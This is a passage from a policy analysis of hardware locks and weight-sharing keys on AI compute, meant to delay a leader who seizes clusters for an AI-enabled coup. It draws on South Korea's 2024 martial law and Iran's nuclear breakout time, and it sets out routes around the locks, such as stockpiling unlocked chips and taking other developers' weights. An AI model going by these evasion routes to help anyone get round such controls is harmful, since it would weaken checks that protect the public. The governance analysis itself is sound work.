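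Nobody can add a strong lock to most of these chips after they are made, because Petrie's circuits have to be built in at the factory. A firmware update, which changes the low-level software that controls a chip, could add a weaker lock. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests such updates for exported chips as an early precaution. It warns that the security features in today's commercial chips are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

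Old unlocked chips would remain useful for some purposes long after locks became standard. Suppose the world starts with 20 million H100e of unlocked chips, total computing power doubles every year, and every new chip has a lock. After four years, unlocked chips would make up only about 6% of the total (1/16). But even if 5% of them failed each year, more than 16 million H100e would still be working, enough for more than 30 clusters of 500,000 H100e each.

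By then, a usurper who needs only a fixed amount of computing power to stay in office could get it from the old chips for many years. If he needs better AI than his opponents have, he may need the newest and largest clusters, and the locks would be a much greater obstacle.

Some states would also prepare for the locks. Barnett expects that governments might stockpile compute if they foresaw restrictions, and might refuse to let outsiders track chips in sensitive military data centers. Vendors' unsold chips are another reserve, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out of its main estimates. Announcing the locks years in advance would give everyone time to buy unlocked chips first.

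### When locks could become common

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could develop adequately secure locks in 18 months to four years. Citing the same research, Ansari says it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have them. The total is five and a half to eight years, so if the companies began serious work in January 2027, locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

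*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a newer forecast, takes about a year off the CNAS timelines, partly because companies such as Tamper Sec and Earendil have been working on secure hardware. The paper describes this adjustment as uncertain and notes that chipmakers might have to start from the beginning if they wanted to build the locks fully into their own designs. It estimates that firmware locks would take only months but would lack strong security guarantees.

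Products now on sale have some of the features of a multi-keyholder lock. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers must pay to activate, and Ansari compares this with a proposal to cut an AI chip to 1% of its performance when its license expires. However, Intel alone controls the activation. Nvidia's H100 can prove to an outsider that its firmware is genuine, but it does not need approval from several parties to run.

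No country appears to require multi-keyholder locks by law. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed location checks on exported chips. The checks could help officials find smuggled chips but would not stop a cluster's host from running it.

Replacement times could therefore remain short for years after the first locked cluster opens. Designers could lengthen them sooner by locking the largest new training sites first, particularly if the owners of those sites retire old chips instead of selling them. A public count of the unlocked chips within each host's reach would help keyholders estimate how much time they would gain by refusing.

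### The United States, China and a Gulf host compared

| | United States | China | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Five American companies own about 14 million H100e, some of it abroad | Chinese companies own about 1 million H100e | The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could hold about 250,000 H100e |
| Domestic production | Some advanced chips, with most coming from Taiwan | Huawei chips from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC | None |
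| Dependence on TSMC | High for new chips | Low for Huawei's current production | Almost total, through American suppliers |
| Dependence on ASML | High for new factories | Cannot buy the most advanced machines, but uses older ones | Indirect, through its suppliers |

The ownership figures are estimates for the end of 2025. The UAE figure is for planned capacity, assuming the same ratio of computing power to electricity as at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

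A US president would have the least trouble replacing a locked cluster. He could get 500,000 H100e by taking less than 4% of the AI compute that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own. He would also have few companies to deal with, since those five held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If their chips had no locks, he could start using some of them as soon as the companies obeyed.

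An embargo would do little at first. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but initially relied on plants in Taiwan to package them. Losing Taiwan would therefore sharply reduce the supply of new chips. It would not affect the 14 million H100e already delivered, except those abroad.

China has far less computing power but is less exposed to foreign keyholders. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. By then Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

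SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that a newer Ascend chip is worth about half an H100. If the 2025 chips were that fast, Huawei supplied about 34,000 H100e a month. If the Chinese government first took nearly every AI chip in the country from its current users, it would have 1 million H100e, and if it kept buying at that rate, it would match Colossus 2 in about 14 months.

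Huawei's main difficulty in 2026 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Imported chips could replace locked compute faster than domestic production if the seller doesn't lock them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, they would exceed everything China could make until at least 2028 or 2029.

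Even if China had enough domestic chips, a cluster built from them might be harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese AI chips as unstable and poorly documented. Developers can train models on these chips, but at a higher cost. This would add more to the time China needed for staffing and setup than to the time it needed to get chips.

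A Gulf host depends most on foreign suppliers. The UAE's government agencies can now buy advanced chips without a US license, so the country could build up a stock of unlocked chips while relations are good. If the US then stopped sales, the monthly supply would fall to roughly zero, apart from smuggled chips. A host that had 50,000 unlocked chips and wanted 500,000 might never get them.

Locks would therefore delay a state longest if it had few unlocked chips and no chip factories. The delay would be shortest in the United States, where most of the largest clusters are and an AI-enabled coup could have the widest consequences. An American scheme would have to cover many companies' data centers, not just one project's.

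### If the weights are out of reach

New hardware does not replace a model that weight shares keep encrypted. The state would have to train another, find one it could download, or take one from a different company. The time needed for training follows from a simple formula:

training time = operations needed ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Suppose training a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, and the cluster achieves 30% of its peak speed. Training would take about 20 days on 500,000 H100e, or 49 days on 200,000. The state in the starting example could finish on its existing 200,000 before the other 300,000 arrived.

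A model that needs ten times as much compute would take about 195 days to train on the full cluster. These times cover only the main training run. The state would also need to gather suitable data, run experiments to choose the design and train the model further to make it useful. An experienced company could do much of this in advance, but a newly assembled government team might waste whole training runs on mistakes.

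Downloading an open model is quicker. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so that gap is a rough guide to how far a downloaded model would be behind the best. The lag may be longer for particular tasks, and companies can stop publishing their weights at any time.

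A usurper could accept an older model for monitoring opponents or writing propaganda. Seven months might matter much more if he needed to outperform other states' cyber defenses, or if the locked model was the first able to replace most human officials. He could also use the downloaded model to help his engineers train a better one.

Taking a model from another company might be the fastest option. If only one American developer used weight shares, a president could demand another developer's weights and run them on requisitioned chips within days. Weight shares would protect a country's best models from this kind of seizure only if every leading developer used them.

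## What delay is worth: South Korea's martial law and Iran's nuclear program

Locks on an AI cluster could hold up a usurper for anything from a few weeks to several years, depending mainly on how many unlocked chips he can get. The delay is useful only if he needs the locked compute to take or keep power, other people notice what he is doing, and somebody able to stop him acts in time:

time to notice + time to respond < delay

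If allied governments need two weeks to learn of a seizure and ten weeks to agree on a response and carry it out, a 13-week delay gives them enough time, but an eight-week delay does not. But a delay does little to hinder a president who can win with loyal police and older, unlocked software.

No one has tested how much a delay helps when the thing being seized is locked compute. South Korea's martial law of 2024 shows how much a short delay can matter when a leader depends on soldiers. The dispute over Iran's nuclear program is a better guide to what governments do with a delay of months or years.

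### The night of December 3, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes powers that belong to others. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members, then 151 of 300, demands it. Yoon therefore had to keep the members from voting.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
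| 10:49 p.m. | Special forces first ask to fly helicopters through restricted airspace over Seoul, and an officer of the Capital Defense Command withholds approval |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree banning political activity, including the Assembly's, takes effect |
| 11:31 p.m. | Army headquarters approves the flight |
| About 11:50 p.m. | The first helicopters land at the Assembly |
| About 12:35 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
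| 1:02 a.m. | The 190 members present vote unanimously to end martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | Yoon and his cabinet lift it |

The officer who held up the helicopters had something like a permission key. He did not know the purpose of the flight, and his refusal delayed the troops by about 40 minutes before his superiors overrode him. If he had agreed at once and every later step had taken as long as it did, soldiers would have entered the building at about 11:50 p.m., when the chamber probably did not yet have 151 members.

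Police closed the gates, but many members climbed the fence. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes citizens, lawmakers and parliament staff barricading the entrances and struggling with soldiers to keep them from the chamber. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, but his troops did not. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to the citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

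The response came only two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration. Yoon had announced his plan on television, so nobody had to discover it, and the members already had the legal power to reverse it.

A periodic license would have expired too late to help, since a cluster with even one day left on its license would have kept working throughout the crisis. Keyholders could have made a difference that night only if President Yoon had needed their approval for a new computing job. An AI-enabled coup also might not depend on soldiers who are reluctant to take part.

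### What the courts did in the following months

The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, and the Constitutional Court held eleven hearings before it removed him on April 4, 2025.

South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld President Yoon's impeachment 8–0 (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). The hearings ran from January 14 to February 25 (U.S.-Asia Law Institute, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). The judges held that they could review a declaration of martial law even though it was a highly political decision (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*).

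The case took 111 days from impeachment to removal. If the soldiers had prevented the vote in December, Yoon could have used those months to arrest his opponents or pressure the judges. He still had armed protection after his impeachment. In January 2025 his security service used barricades to block investigators who came to arrest him, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026). The investigators arrested him on their second attempt, on January 15.

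In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstructing that arrest and for related offenses. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he was also appealing a 30-year term over drone flights that prosecutors say he ordered to provoke North Korea. A district court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading the insurrection. The appeals court will rule in that case on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)).

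Yoon's convicted justice minister, Park Sung-jae, was in a position closer to a keyholder's. He told one official to have the person in charge of exit bans report to work, and another to check how much room the prisons had. An appeals court ruled in October 2026 that these instructions amounted to a key role in the insurrection, though it cut his sentence from 25 years to nine (The Korea Times, *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years*, 2026). A keyholder who signs a usurper's job could face a similar charge if the attempt fails, which is a reason to refuse while the outcome is uncertain.

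### How quickly coups are decided

Like Yoon's attempt, many others have been short. Spain's attempted coup of February 1981 collapsed in about 18 hours, Turkey's of July 2016 overnight, and the Soviet one of August 1991 in three days. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010. About half succeeded, which by their definition means the plotters held power for at least seven days.

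Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, attributes the speed to how officers choose sides. Most want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so they watch for signs of who will win. Plotters therefore rush to seize a broadcasting station and announce that they are already in control, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them and go along.

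On this account, a delay of hours can be decisive at the start, when officers are still choosing sides. A delay of several months that begins a week later may matter much less, because by then the usurper has appointed his own commanders. These findings come mostly from military coups, whereas a leader already in office can spread a takeover over years. An AI-enabled coup could follow either pattern.

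### How the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time

Iran's breakout time is the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put the breakout time at two to three months. The deal, between Iran and six major powers, was meant to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

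A simple estimate shows how the deal could achieve this:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Physicists measure this work in separative work units. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, and Iran's basic centrifuge does about 0.9 a year. With about 19,000 installed machines, Iran would have needed about three and a half months, and its stock of partly enriched uranium shortened that further. The deal allowed 5,060 machines to enrich uranium, which would take about 13 months to do the same work. It also cut the stock by about 98%, to 300 kilograms, because a large stock would have made the limit on machines nearly useless.

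The year was meant to give inspectors time to detect a breakout and other governments time to then negotiate, impose sanctions or, if those failed, prepare a military strike. The deal also gave them one response that governments friendly to Iran could not block. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

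### What happened after the United States withdrew

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran within the main limits. Iran stayed within them until July 2019. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, but most of the work needed to get there is already done at 60%. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

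Inspectors reported these steps as they happened, though Iran restricted their access from 2021. Other governments had years to respond. They tried sanctions and talks on reviving the deal, and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iranian sites, but none of this restored the one-year margin.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on June 22. The Pentagon said the strikes had set the program back by up to two years, while American intelligence analysts estimated a few months in an early assessment. The inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the strikes they could not verify where the uranium was. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September 2025 despite Russian and Chinese opposition.

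The United States and Israel bombed Iran again in 2026. Delay had given governments many chances to respond, but they had not settled the dispute. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran needed to build a nuclear weapon, but they also made it harder for outsiders to see what it was doing. Bombing a seized data center could have the same effect, since it would destroy the chips but not reveal whether someone had already copied the model.

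Iran is an imperfect comparison. As far as inspectors know, it never tried to make weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, so the one-year margin was never tested in the emergency it was meant for. Uranium enrichment is also easier to measure than progress toward a powerful AI model.

### Why the time to respond shrinks as compute grows

Even if neither side visibly advances, the time to respond can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a model of two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause AI development. Both freeze their AI capabilities but keep building data centers, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

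If the follower secretly restarts its program on the first day of the pause, it reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months, twice its original lag. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's existing discoveries, but this source runs out as the follower catches up. To stay ahead, the leader has to detect the breach and restart its own program within those 12 months.

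If the follower waits two years before it cheats, the gap between the two countries' AI systems is the same, but the follower has 16 times as much computing power and four times the research capacity, and it catches up in 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls by less than a factor of four because extra chips do not help the follower absorb the leader's discoveries faster.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. In his example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, and 1 if they race. If monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught gets only the payoff from racing, so cheating stops being worthwhile when

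m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)] ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

As the time to respond, w, gets shorter, the countries need more monitoring, m. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, and at that level w must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this minimum 18.9 months into the pause, after which a voluntary agreement would leave each country worse off than racing.

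| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would fall behind for a while but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

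The direction of the result applies to locked compute better than the dates do. If a host's monthly supply of unlocked chips doubles, the host can replace a locked cluster of a given size at least twice as fast, even with the locks intact. Keyholders who once had a year to organize a response may later have six months or less, so they would need to recalculate the delay regularly and respond faster.

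### Losing the ability to respond

Gan's model has a calculable deadline. In his August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett doubts that anyone could identify one in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained it. Governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it, so he advises them to act early.

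He lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder, and rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. The almost irreversible ones include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because a later government could change its mind.

Barnett, who is mainly concerned with dangerous AI rather than usurpers, points out that a state cannot yet prove to others that it has deleted every copy of a model. If a usurper finished training a model on replacement hardware, other governments could not verify a later promise to delete it. The deadline for keyholders is therefore the end of training, and other governments should plan to respond before then, even if the usurper would need several more months to put the model to use.

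### A refused signature as an alarm

A usurper who needs other people's signatures has to ask for them, and the request may be the earliest warning anyone gets. Finke mentions that countries in an AI agreement could hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, though he does not assume this in his analysis. Without such keys, he expects countries to comply mainly to protect their reputations. With them, a government would also have to request signatures, which others could see. If the keyholders refused, it would have to give up the computing job or openly attack the mechanism that enforces the key requirement.

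If Singh is right about how officers choose sides, a public refusal could also influence people inside the country, who would learn from it that the leader still lacks something he needs and that others have already said no. The 40-minute refusal in Seoul had no such effect, because the public did not learn of it until later.

Routine refusals could hide a refusal meant as a warning. If keyholders review 1,000 jobs a year and reject 2% of them for routine reasons, they issue 20 refusals, and one more attracts little attention. Keyholders could solve this with a separate public warning reserved for suspected coercion or an attempt to seize power. They would have to use it rarely, and a secrecy order might forbid it.

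Somebody also has to be ready to act on the warning. The Iran deal's automatic sanctions are a useful model because governments agreed on them in advance. A treaty on locked compute could stop chip shipments 48 hours after a verified warning unless most of its members voted otherwise. But Iran did not give in when the sanctions returned, so an automatic response can still be too weak.

### Whether the delay would deter a usurper

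Locks could deter some usurpers from trying at all. A rational usurper who would gain G from success and lose L from failure tries only if his chance of success is above L ÷ (G + L). If G and L are equal, that threshold is 50%. A lock that cut his chance from 60% to 45% would then deter him, even though an attempt might still succeed.

The threat of prison makes failure worse for a leader, but Yoon's case is a reason not to rely on it as a deterrent. South Korean courts sentenced a former president, Chun Doo-hwan, to death in 1996 for his part in an earlier coup and the killings that followed. He received a pardon the next year. Yoon knew this history and still declared martial law. A leader may overestimate his chances, hope for a pardon, or expect to go to prison anyway once he leaves office, in which case failure would leave him little worse off.

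Foreign governments could also deter a host by threatening to sabotage its replacement hardware. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a world in which countries hold back one another's AI projects with such threats. They worry that this arrangement would be stable only if countries could both see and reach their rivals' projects. A keyholder's refusal to sign would help other countries see a project, but it would not help them reach replacement chips in an underground hall.

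### A planner who stockpiles first

A usurper who expects the locks to delay him can collect unlocked chips before he shows his intentions. Prosecutors say Yoon discussed martial law with his defense minister and others about ten times, starting in March 2024, about nine months before he declared it. In nine months, a government could buy or requisition many chips and describe them as equipment for the army. By the time keyholders refused a job, their refusal might not hinder it at all.

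The Iran deal limited the country's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. Members of a multi-keyholder scheme could similarly cap the number of unlocked chips each host may keep, and treat any breach of the cap as a warning in itself. A large purchase would then alert them months before any request for signatures.

This works only if outsiders can count the chips. Barnett points out that even an honest state must convince its rivals that it has no significant hidden stock, and suggests that satellite images, power use and supply records might partly replace inspections of sensitive sites. These sources would probably reveal a new gigawatt data center but could miss several small ones.

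### Rivals who keep advancing

If keyholders delay a country's most advanced AI work, its rivals can use the time. A president could make this argument whether or not he was planning a coup, and it might persuade keyholders who care about their country's security to sign the job they were supposed to stop.

Gan's model partly addresses this objection. A leader with a six-month advantage can stop completely for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, so a refusal lasting a few weeks would use up little of that time. The leader also doesn't need to stop completely. In his main example, it stays ahead if it uses just under 1% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, though this leaves almost no time to respond to a surprise. Keyholders could therefore reject one suspicious training run and approve the rest.

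The reply is weaker when the rival is strong. A rival that had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. Keyholders would then have to settle a disputed refusal quickly, perhaps by letting a second panel inspect the job within a few days. An agreement that restrained both countries would reduce the pressure further, but keyholders cannot create one by withholding a signature.

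### A takeover too slow for any delay

A legal takeover may take several years longer than the delay from a lock. A leader who followed Orbán's path of autocratic legalism could change the courts and the election rules while he waited for replacement chips, without doing anything sudden enough to make others respond.

A delay could still be valuable if it lasted until an election that voters could win. With elections every four years, a 12-month delay starting at a random time would have a 25% chance of including one. With elections every two years, as for the US Congress, the chance would be 50%. But a leader could choose to seize the cluster just after an election, and a 12-month delay would then run out before the next one.

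Keyholders could also use the time to make the takeover more visible by publishing each job they rejected and why. A series of refusals over two years might show a pattern that no single law revealed. This would help only while independent newspapers, courts or opposition parties could still act on the information. If a patient leader had already captured those institutions, the locks would mostly delay his use of AI, and he could keep his other powers.
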